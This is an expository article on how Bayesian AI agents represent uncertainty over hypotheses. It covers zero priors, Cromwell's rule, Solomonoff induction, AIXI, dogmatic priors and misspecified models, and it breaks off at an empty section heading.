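# How an AI Agent Can Represent Uncertainty over Hypotheses It Cannot Rule Out

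## Agents, hypotheses and why a prior of zero is permanent

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and uses them to choose actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person. Hardly any agent knows exactly how its surroundings will respond, so it has to act on guesses. The standard theory for handling these guesses is Bayesian: the agent assigns a probability to each description of the world that it takes seriously, updates those probabilities as observations arrive, and picks the action with the best result on average. This works well when there are few descriptions and one of them is true, but it runs into problems when there are infinitely many or nobody has thought of the true one. The agent still needs some way to treat the possibilities it cannot rule out. If it gives them a probability of zero, then, with one exception,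 later evidence will never correct this.

### Beliefs, evidence and choice

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general version of the problem. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible percept, given the history and the action just taken.

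A hypothesis is a description of how the environment might respond to the agent's actions, or of what the agent's goal might be. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which the agent gives any weight. Each one starts with a prior, its probability before the evidence comes in. Its likelihood is the probability of the evidence on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. Conditionalization combines the two by Bayes' rule into a posterior, the probability after the evidence:

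P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E) is the average probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same operation as setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplying the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Odds are easier to use when calculating by hand. The new odds between two hypotheses equal the old odds times the ratio of their likelihoods.

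To choose an action, the agent needs utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities across the hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's current probability. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that in the simplest case, a single decision with known probabilities, an agent that maximizes expected utility can discard its observation once it has computed the posterior.

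Suppose a controller runs a water pump and has two hypotheses, that the pump is working properly and that it is failing. An alarm may or may not sound in a given hour. The controller can keep the pump running or shut it down.

| | Pump sound | Pump failing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of an alarm in an hour | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Utility of running | 10 | −50 |
| Utility of shutting down | 0 | 0 |

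Before any alarm, running has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and shutting down has 0, so the controller runs the pump. Then the alarm sounds. The old odds were 9 to 1 in favour of a sound pump and the likelihood ratio is 1 to 8, which makes the new odds 9 to 8. The probability of failure is now 8/17, about 0.47. Running has fallen to an expected utility of roughly −18, and the controller shuts the pump down. (The switch comes when the probability of failure passes one in six.)

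An agent that plans many steps ahead computes the same sum for each whole policy, adding up future rewards. It may then pick an action partly for what it will learn from the result.

### Zero times anything

If the designer is confident in the pump and instead sets the prior for failure to zero, Bayes' rule multiplies 0.8 by 0 when the alarm sounds, and the posterior is 0. Each posterior serves as the prior for the next update, so it stays at 0 even if the alarm sounds every hour for a month. The controller therefore keeps running the pump, even after it breaks.

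With a prior of one in a million, the controller would have shut the pump down that same day. Each alarm multiplies the odds of failure by eight, assuming the hours are independent given the state of the pump. Six alarms in a row therefore raise the probability of failure from one in a million to about 0.21, which is past the threshold.

In general, if P(H) = 0, then P(H and E) = 0, because "H and E" can never be more probable than H alone. Dividing by any positive P(E) then gives P(H | E) = 0. Likewise, if P(H) = 1, then P(H | E) = 1. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, points out that updating also creates new certainties, since an agent that conditionalizes on E gives E probability 1 from then on. If a scientist conditionalizes on a measurement that her assistant misreported, she can never take it back by the ordinary rule. To avoid this, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey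 proposed an update rule that shifts probability towards the reported evidence without making it certain.

Logarithms make the difference between tiny and zero easier to see. On a log-odds scale, each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a finite amount, and, as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes, probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinitely far out. Meulemans and colleagues cite a related result that a Bayesian agent's total loss from imperfect predictions has an upper bound proportional to log(1/w), where w is the agent's prior for the true environment. Lowering that prior from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound, but lowering it to zero removes the bound.

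The proof that a prior of zero is permanent divides by P(E), so it does not apply when the evidence itself had probability zero. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, uses this gap to defend some priors of zero. On broader accounts of conditional probability, such as Karl Popper's, P(H | E) is basic rather than defined by division, so an agent can go from zero to high confidence in H if E also had probability zero. For example, an astronomer who learns an asteroid's exact velocity has learned something with prior probability zero, if velocity varies continuously. Rescorla bases his method for recovering from certainties on such cases. The drawback is that the agent has to store extra conditional probabilities, because the unconditional ones no longer determine them.

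The exception does not apply to the pump controller. A sound pump can produce either an alarm or silence in any hour, so every finite log of alarms has positive probability and the ordinary proof applies each hour. The same is true of any agent that has finitely many possible percepts and gives positive probability to at least one hypothesis under which every percept is always possible.

### Cromwell's rule and regularity

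The statistician Dennis Lindley turned this into a rule and named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 implored the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* describes the rule as reserving probability 1 for what logic can show to be true and probability 0 for what logic can show to be false. Lindley's favourite example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives it a probability of one in a million can be persuaded by astronauts returning with samples of the cheese, but someone who gives it zero cannot.

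Philosophers discuss a closely related principle called regularity, which requires every possibility to have a probability above 0. Versions differ on what counts as possible. For Easwaran, a rational agent gives a proposition probability 0 only if it is false in every situation she still leaves open. Others require a positive probability for every logically possible proposition. This is more demanding, and ordinary conditionalization violates it at the first update, because learning E gives "not E" probability 0 even though "not E" is still logically possible. Easwaran's version need not conflict with conditionalization, because learning E can rule out the situations in which E is false.

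The philosopher David Lewis argued for regularity in 1980 on the grounds that an agent without it would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Another argument, which goes back to John Kemeny and Abner Shimony in 1955, concerns betting. If an agent gives A probability zero, its fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if A is true is zero. Selling the bet at that price exposes the agent to a possible loss with no possible gain, which no sensible agent would call fair. Easwaran replies that when the expected value is exactly zero, the agent can consider more than expected value. It can decline to sell the bet because it might lose money and cannot make any.

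That answer seems right to the extent that the agent keeps and consults a separate record of what is possible. An agent that ranks actions by expected utility alone can't use such a record to break ties. But Lewis's complaint matters more for an agent that must learn, and the exception about zero-probability evidence only partly answers it, as the pump example shows.

What counts as "shown by logic" is also open to dispute. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper on reasoners who are uncertain about mathematics, considers extending Cromwell's rule to sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Its reasoner can break the extended rule at finite times, but in the limit it assigns a positive probability to every sentence that its axioms do not refute.

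### Three meanings of "cannot rule out"

Obeying Cromwell's rule is trivial with two hypotheses about a pump. With a larger set of hypotheses, the difficulty depends on what kind of set it is.

An agent can give every hypothesis a positive prior even if there are infinitely many, provided they fit on a numbered list, as all computer programs do. If the first gets 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, the priors add up to 1. But the agent cannot give them all the same positive prior. The statistician Bruno de Finetti illustrated this with a fair lottery that has a ticket for every whole number. Any equal positive probability, however small, would add up to more than 1 after enough tickets, so each ticket's probability would have to be zero. Somebody therefore has to decide which hypotheses come early on the list and get the larger priors.

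**A continuum of hypotheses.** The bias of a coin could be any number between 0 and 1, and no list, even an infinite one, contains all of those numbers. But if probabilities are real numbers, at most countably many mutually exclusive hypotheses (no more than fit on such a list) can have positive probability. At most one can have a probability above 1/2, at most two can have one above 1/3, and in general fewer than n can have one above 1/n, since n of them would sum to more than 1. Every positive probability is above 1/n for some n, so we can list all the hypotheses with positive probability by writing down any above 1/2, then any others above 1/3, and so on. In a continuum, nearly all hypotheses are left off this list and get probability zero.

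A prior of zero often does little harm. Suppose an agent spreads its prior evenly over the possible biases of a coin, so that each interval gets a probability equal to its length. The hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair has probability zero, and it still does after 50 heads in 100 tosses. Yet about 95% of the posterior then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent predicts the next toss well. The zero does harm if the agent needs to know the exact bias, or if the prior gave zero to an entire interval.

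Pruss (2019), in *Regularity*, suggests a way round the limit. A fixed language can describe only countably many situations (he notes some set-theoretic worries), and a classical probability measure can give every describable, non-empty event a positive probability even when the underlying space is a continuum. One way to build such a measure is to list the events, pick a point inside each, and assign the points probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This looks like the right approach for a machine that stores each hypothesis as a finite string, and it replaces the continuum with a list. However, the probability is no longer spread evenly, and someone must again choose which descriptions come first.

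**Hypotheses nobody has formulated.** Perhaps the pump is sound and the alarm has a wiring fault. If the designer never thought of that, the controller assigns it no probability. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, counts this as a second way to violate regularity, the first being to give a possibility probability zero. In practice the two can have the same effect, because the controller has already divided all its probability between "sound with a working alarm" and "failing".

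One response is to reserve some prior probability for a catch-all hypothesis, the claim that the truth is something not yet formulated. But the catch-all has no obvious likelihood. For example, it is unclear how probable an alarm is, given that its explanation is one nobody has thought of.

It is also unclear how an agent should revise its probabilities when it discovers the missing idea. One rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old propositions unchanged. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) proposes a model without that restriction, in which a discovery can change how the agent sees the old possibilities. The pump example supports this model. When the controller realizes that alarms can have faulty wiring, it should lower the probability that the pump has a fault relative to the probability that it is sound, because the alarm was its only evidence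 of a fault.

### Three representations and four tests

There are three main candidates for representing this kind of uncertainty. The first is ordinary real-valued probability spread over a list, which is meant to ensure that evidence can raise the probability of any hypothesis that can be listed. The universal prior is an example: it is a weighted mixture of everything a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs. The second is infinitesimal probability, which uses the hyperreal numbers. These include positive numbers smaller than every positive real, and Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed using them so that even a single point in a continuum could have a probability above zero. The third is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. It suits an agent with no good grounds for choosing one prior over another.

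For a countable class of hypotheses, Meulemans and colleagues give the classical guarantee that the agent can learn. If the true environment has a positive prior, the agent's predictions converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities of what it will see. This guarantee covers only the policy the agent actually follows, not what would have happened had it acted otherwise.

The representation should also determine an action, or at least come with a rule that does. Suppose the pump's probability of failure is anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3. Running it then has an expected utility between 7 and −8, against 0 for shutting it down, so the range alone doesn't determine which action is better. Under a rule that considers only the worst case, as Simeone recommends for credal sets, the agent would shut the pump down.

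An agent that considers every computable environment may need values that no computer can calculate exactly. Theorists classify such values by how far they are from being computable, and the choice of how to represent the agent's beliefs can change the classification. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that interpreting those beliefs as a credal set brings the agent's value function closer to being computable.

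The last test is whether the choice of prior is arbitrary. Bayes' rule turns priors into posteriors but, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* observes, doesn't specify where the priors come from. Suppose a second pump controller has a prior for failure of 0.001 instead of 0.1. After one alarm, the original controller shuts the pump down and the second keeps it running, even though both have the same evidence. Two more alarms would bring them into agreement. Subjective Bayesians, who accept any coherent prior, rely on this kind of convergence to answer the charge of arbitrariness, but it does little to help a controller that has to decide after the first alarm.

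## Spreading ordinary probability over infinitely many hypotheses

De Finetti's lottery shows that an agent cannot give every hypothesis on an infinite list the same positive prior. Giving each a prior of 0 seems to fail too, because the priors then add up to 0 instead of 1.

That last step depends on countable additivity, the axiom that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. De Finetti rejected this axiom and required only finite additivity, which applies the sum rule to finitely many possibilities at a time. Each ticket in his lottery can then have probability zero even though some ticket is certain to win, and the even-numbered tickets together can have probability 1/2. An agent with such a prior favours no hypothesis over any other.

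But the agent can then no longer learn in the usual way which hypothesis is true. Every hypothesis on the list has a prior of zero, and updating on evidence of positive probability leaves it at zero, as it did when the pump controller updated on the alarms. The agent also can't find P(E) by adding up prior times likelihood, because every term is zero.

The agent can also lose money for certain. Say there are two independent lotteries of this kind, and a bet pays a dollar if the second winning number is higher than the first. By symmetry, the agent gives this a probability of at most 1/2, so it will sell the bet for 50 cents. Then it sees the first number. Whatever that number is, only finitely many numbers are as low or lower, so the agent becomes certain that the second number is higher and will buy the bet back for 99 cents.

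An agent that keeps countable additivity has to let its weights shrink towards zero along the list. If the weight halves at each step, so that the k-th hypothesis gets 2^-k, hypothesis number 1,000 gets less than 10^-300. Weights of 1/(k(k+1)) also sum to 1 but shrink much more slowly, so the same hypothesis gets about one in a million.

### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed using computer programs as the list of hypotheses. The construction starts with a programming language or, formally, a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can imitate every other computer. Programs are strings of bits, and no complete program can be the beginning of a longer one.

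A program of L bits gets the weight 2^-L. These weights cannot sum to more than 1, because 2^-L is the chance that tosses of a fair coin spell out that program, and a run of tosses can begin with only one complete program. Each program defines a hypothesis, which assigns a probability to every finite string of observations. The mixture is the weighted sum:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x)

Here x is the string of observations so far and ν runs over the hypotheses. The weight w(ν) is proportional to 2^-K(ν), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of its shortest program. To predict the next bit, the agent divides ξ of the extended string by ξ(x). This amounts to conditionalization, since hypotheses that gave the past observations a high probability have more influence on the next prediction. An alternative to ξ(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when it is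 fed random bits. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

Suppose only three hypotheses matter. A program for a fair coin takes 12 bits, one for "zeros forever" takes 20, and one for "ten zeros, then ones forever" takes 40. The first ten observations are all zeros. A fair coin produces ten zeros with probability 2^-10, so its weight drops from 2^-12 to 2^-22. The other two hypotheses predicted the zeros with certainty, so they keep their weights of 2^-20 and 2^-40. "Zeros forever" is now four times as probable as the coin, and the third hypothesis has negligible probability. The probability that the next bit is zero is about 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

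### What a small weight costs

The main guarantee for the mixture takes two lines to prove. All the terms in the sum are zero or positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. For any hypothesis μ in the class and any string x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x)

This property is called dominance. To see what it implies, measure a forecaster's errors by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to what then happened. The loss is 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Probabilities of successive observations multiply, so their log losses add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole string. Taking −log₂ of both sides of the inequality gives

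−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w(μ))

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of μ by at most log₂(1/w(μ)). If μ is true, averaging over the strings μ generates gives the same limit on the expected excess loss. For a true hypothesis with weight 2^-100, the excess loss is at most 100 bits, however long the agent keeps predicting. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the inequality holds on every individual sequence, whatever produced it.

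A hundred bits of log loss is small over an infinite future. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use an inequality that converts log loss into squared error, and 100 bits limits the total squared error to about 69. For a sequence of zeros and ones, on average at most about 3,500 predictions will ever be off by 0.1 or more.

The bound doesn't limit when the losses occur, though. If the world produces a million zeros and then switches to ones, the mixture will by then give zeros a very high probability, so most of the loss will come at the switch. The mixture can also do worse than a specialized program. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) observes that on an endless run of zeros, a program that predicts only zeros has no loss, while the mixture always has some.

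### AIXI: from prediction to action

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used the mixture to define an agent called AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces its parts to older ideas: Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, Ockham's preference for simple ones, Bayes's rule for updating, and Richard Bellman's equation for planning.

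The hypotheses are now environments, and AIXI combines them into a mixture as before. For each available action, it considers every percept that might follow and adds the immediate reward to the value of the best next action. It then averages these sums, weighting each by the mixture's current probability for that percept, to get the action's value. It calculates the values of later actions in the same way. Later rewards count for less, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the sums finite. AIXI takes the action with the highest value.

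*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher average reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. It is also uncomputable, but Hutter reports that an approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a variant that works with the agent's future returns, rounded to a grid, instead of a model of the environment.

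### The choice of language

The lengths in the three-hypothesis example depend on the programming language. In another language, "ten zeros, then ones for ever" might take 20 bits and "zeros for ever" might take 40. After the same ten zeros, the probability of another zero would then be 0.1 instead of 0.9.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) connects this to Nelson Goodman's riddle about the colour "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed, so every green emerald seen so far is also grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but only in a language that has a short word for green.

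The usual defence begins with the invariance theorem. Any universal language can run programs from any other through a translator, so switching languages changes the length of every program by at most some constant c. A poor choice of language therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total log loss in prediction. But c can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors assign to a given sequence can take any value, depending on the languages chosen.

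Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the mixture predicts well. The proof uses only dominance, which requires every hypothesis to have positive weight but doesn't require simpler ones to have more. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* gives this some support by proving that some predictors have the same optimality properties without being Solomonoff priors. The preference for short programs still determines how much data an agent needs to learn each hypothesis, which matters a great deal when it has little. To rely on that preference, the designer needs a reason beyond the theorem to think that the true hypothesis is short in the chosen language.

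### Approximations and Neth's dilemma

No computer can calculate the mixture's predictions. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic shows why. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that repeatedly runs the predictor and outputs a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's loss on this sequence is at least 1 bit at every step, so its total loss is infinite. But the mixture's total loss is finite on any sequence that a program generates, so the mixture cannot be a computable predictor.

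A computer can still approximate ξ(x) by running more and more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that outputs x. The estimate never goes down, so it approaches the true value from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, and the ratio can rise or fall, so the agent can never be sure that further computing has made its prediction more accurate.

Neth argues that defenders of the universal prior give conflicting replies to these two problems. When critics object that the prior depends on a language, defenders answer that the differences between priors based on different languages disappear with enough data. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so they agree on which events have probability zero. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that their predictions therefore converge with probability 1. Critics also object that nobody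 can compute the prior, and defenders reply that a computable approximation is enough.

But by Putnam's argument, a computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. A second approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, and then the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which implies that the second approximation must then give a positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. His simplest example uses two computable priors, one that treats every bit as a fair coin toss and one that gives probability one to endless zeros. The two will not converge, however many zeros they are updated on.

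One could allow only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero. They would then all rule out certain computable sequences in advance, and Neth objects that the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions.

Sterkenburg takes the criticism further. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and finite limits. He concludes that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

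This seems right as a reply to anyone who offers the universal prior as an objective starting point. It is a weaker objection to a designer who writes down a computable list of hypotheses and chooses weights for them, because the dominance bound holds for every mixture, including computable ones. The designer still has to defend the list and the weights.

Researchers have also tried to approximate the mixture with neural networks, by training them on the output of random programs of limited length and running time. Li and Teng work out how much of the guarantee survives if training is slightly imperfect. Suppose the network's total log loss, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture, exceeds the mixture's own loss by η bits. In an environment of weight w, the limit on the network's total squared error is then of order

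log(1/w) + η/w

The second term is provably unavoidable in the worst case. For a weight of 2^-20 and a gap of 0.01 bits, the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500.

The proof modifies a predictor by replacing its predictions with coin tosses after a string of observations that is very improbable under the mixture. Few training sequences begin with that string, so the average loss barely changes. Averaged over all environments by their prior weights, the excess squared error is at most about 0.7η. But in an environment that always begins with that string, the predictor makes the bad predictions every time. A network can therefore score very well on average and still fail in the improbable environments that the universal prior was supposed to cover.

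Li and Teng suggest giving families of important but rare environments more weight in training, which requires knowing in advance which families are important. If a fraction λ of the training sequences comes from such a family, λ replaces w in the bound on the family's average excess error.

### Worlds that no program describes

Even the exact mixture leaves some worlds out. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens offer to sell humanity black boxes that solve the halting problem: given any program, a box reports whether it would eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs. Scientists test a sample box in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. A person might well come to believe the aliens. An agent with Solomonoff's prior never could, because no program describes a world that contains such a box, and the hypothesis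 starts at zero. (AIXI is uncomputable too, so a world that contains a second AIXI is also missing from its list.)

A richer language for hypotheses still leaves some possibilities with probability zero. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues this from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal system cannot define truth for its own statements. A device that decided the truth of every statement in the new language would have no finite description in that language, so it too would get probability zero.

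When Dai (2009) returned to the problem in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the mixture only has to do as well as any computable way of predicting the universe, which doesn't require the universe itself to be computable. If a scientist's reasoning is computable, the mixture includes her forecasts, even when she is reasoning about uncomputable things. Suppose she trusts the box and uses its answers to forecast which programs will stop. Some program in the mixture makes the same forecasts, so the mixture's loss can exceed hers by only a fixed number of bits.

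This is a good answer for prediction because dominance holds on every sequence, whatever its source. It helps a real agent less, because a computable approximation can do worse than another computable predictor by an amount that grows without limit. It also covers only what the agent will observe. If an agent's goal depends on whether some program runs forever, which a finite set of observations may not settle, the agent still has no hypothesis under which the box is always right.

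### Universal priors that prevent exploration

The guarantees for prediction don't carry over to action. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs priors that give every computable environment a positive weight but keep AIXI from ever trying anything new.

The construction starts from any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever on a machine with two levers. It then defines a trap environment. While the agent follows the policy, the trap produces percepts with exactly the same probabilities as an ordinary universal mixture ξ. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the trap gives a reward of 0 from then on. The new mixture gives this trap a weight of 1/2 and gives ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Because the new mixture still contains everything in ξ, every environment keeps a positive weight.

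At the start, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the trap. Each pull of the left lever produces a percept that is equally probable under the trap and ξ, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 100 to 1. Pulling the right lever is worth nothing if the trap is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is less than 0.01. The agent will keep pulling the left lever as long as it expects more reward from it than from the right one. The left lever's average reward might be 0.1 and the right lever's 0.9, but the agent could find this out only by pulling the right lever.

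Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It predicts almost as well as the original. The new mixture is always at least ε/2 times ξ, so by the dominance argument its total log loss exceeds that of ξ by less than 8 bits over all time. So a change in the weights that hardly affects prediction can ruin the agent's choices. The classical guarantee of learning doesn't help, because it doesn't cover actions the agent avoids.

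This also weakens the claim that AIXI is optimal on average, because the average uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible average under a different universal prior. They also describe a second bad prior, under which every action looks equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third, which stops AIXItl (AIXI with limits on program length and computing time) from acting at all.

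Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the programming languages behind these priors are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A definition could require a short translator to and from some standard language, but it would then have to say which language is the standard. They also note that a designer who can set the weights freely can give a Bayesian agent a dogmatic prior over almost any class of environments that respond to its actions, not only classes defined by programs. Exceptions include an agent that predicts a sequence and cares only about its next reward, because no later punishment can deter it.

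The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized its expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another method, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the language. To do this, BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it can still do from its current position, so an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where every policy earns almost nothing.

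## When the true hypothesis is missing from the agent's list

The classical guarantee of learning assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list. If it isn't, the agent can keep predicting badly forever while growing more confident. Most real agents don't have the true environment on their list, partly because the world contains other agents that are trying to predict them.

### What Bayesian learning guarantees

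The strongest general guarantee is the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Let P be the agent's probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and let Q be the distribution that generates them. Suppose every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with probability 1 under Q, the largest difference between the probabilities P and Q give to any future event, conditional on the observations so far, shrinks to zero as the number of observations grows. Statisticians call this merging of opinions, because P and Q can also be the beliefs of two agents who see the same data.

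The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the ratio of the probability of the data so far under Q to its probability under P. With probability 1 under Q, this ratio converges to a positive, finite number. If P and Q still disagreed sharply about some future event, learning whether it happened would tend to move the ratio, so their disagreements must fade as the ratio converges.

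An agent that gives the true hypothesis a positive prior always meets the condition. P is then a weighted average of Q and the agent's other hypotheses, so any event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this positive weight on Q a grain of truth.

An agent that spreads its prior over every possible bias of a coin doesn't meet the condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. QuantEcon simulates two such agents watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. Both assign probability 0 to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.65, although its true probability is 1. One agent starts with a forecast of 0.11 for heads and the other with 0.89, but after 600 tosses their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why they still converge.

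That kind of convergence is less dependable. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) recounts that the statistician David Freedman proved in the 1960s that, if each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, the agent will converge on the truth as long as it gives some probability to every region around the truth, however small. He also proved that this is not enough when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For any two hypotheses about the chances, there is then a prior that gives positive probability to every region around the first, yet leads the agent towards certainty in the second when the first is true.

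### The closest hypothesis on the list

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 30% of the time. Both are false. The posterior will favour the one with the lower relative entropy, which is the average extra log loss per toss from forecasting with the hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. The relative entropy is about 0.03 bits per toss for the 60% hypothesis and 0.13 bits for the 30% hypothesis. The difference accumulates, so after 100 tosses, an agent that started with even odds will typically favour the 60% hypothesis by about 800 to 1.

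*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended this kind of result to very large families of hypotheses. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy, provided that the family is not too complex and the prior puts enough weight near those hypotheses.

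When two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on either. Suppose its two hypotheses about the fair coin are that it lands heads 30% of the time and 70% of the time. The odds between them are 7/3 raised to the power of heads minus tails. After 100 tosses that difference is typically around 10 in either direction, which gives odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 in favour of one of the false hypotheses. The difference also returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent keeps switching between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other. Berk gave an example showing that the posterior need not converge in any sense.

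In either case, the agent cannot tell from the posterior alone that the true hypothesis is missing. Conditionalization only compares the listed hypotheses with one another, so the odds can reach 800 to 1 whether the favourite is true or just predicts the data better than the other false hypotheses.

Sometimes the closest hypothesis is good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an agent estimating a curve from noisy measurements can learn the right curve even if it wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed. But an agent that acts also affects what data it gets, and therefore which of its hypotheses fits best. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that the actions of such agents sometimes never converge.

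Things can also go wrong when the observations are not independent draws. Gelb gives an example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. An agent assumes that the tosses of a coin are independent and that all biases are equally likely. After s heads in n tosses, it uses Laplace's rule of succession to give heads a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. If the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, this forecast approaches 1/2, the best the agent's list allows. But suppose the tosses come in blocks that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on.

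| Block just finished | Tosses so far | Forecast for the same outcome again | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 7 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 11/17 = 0.65 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 22/33 = 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 43/65 = 0.66 | 64 heads |

At the end of every block, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that never occurs in the next block. Its forecast takes roughly a third of that block to return to 1/2, so each run of bad forecasts is twice as long as the one before. Its average log loss is about 0.92 bits per toss, only slightly better than the 1 bit it would get by always forecasting 1/2. A short program generates the sequence exactly, so Solomonoff's mixture would have a total log loss of only a fixed number of bits.

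After 20 blocks, or about a million tosses, the agent is 95% confident that the probability of heads is within 0.001 of 1/3. One block later, it is at least as confident that the probability is within 0.001 of 2/3.

### Worlds that contain the agent or its equals

A designer could fix the coin agent by adding one hypothesis. Gelb argues that in general no such fix exists, because an agent can't specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. The agent's hardware is part of the world, so an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, along with everything else. Other agents cause the same difficulty. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy says that Bayesian agents therefore have "a dogmatic belief that the world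 has low computational complexity".

A commenter on Gelb's essay objects that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that can choose the input can submit a network of n points in which every pair is connected. The first function returns n and the second returns 1, so one query is enough to tell them apart. The reply in the same discussion is that such cases are contrived. It is hard to imagine a list of hypotheses that people could write down, that an agent could feasibly learn from, and that contained an exact description of the universe. This seems right, though the objection shows that computational difficulty alone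 doesn't make a hypothesis unlearnable.

### The grain of truth problem

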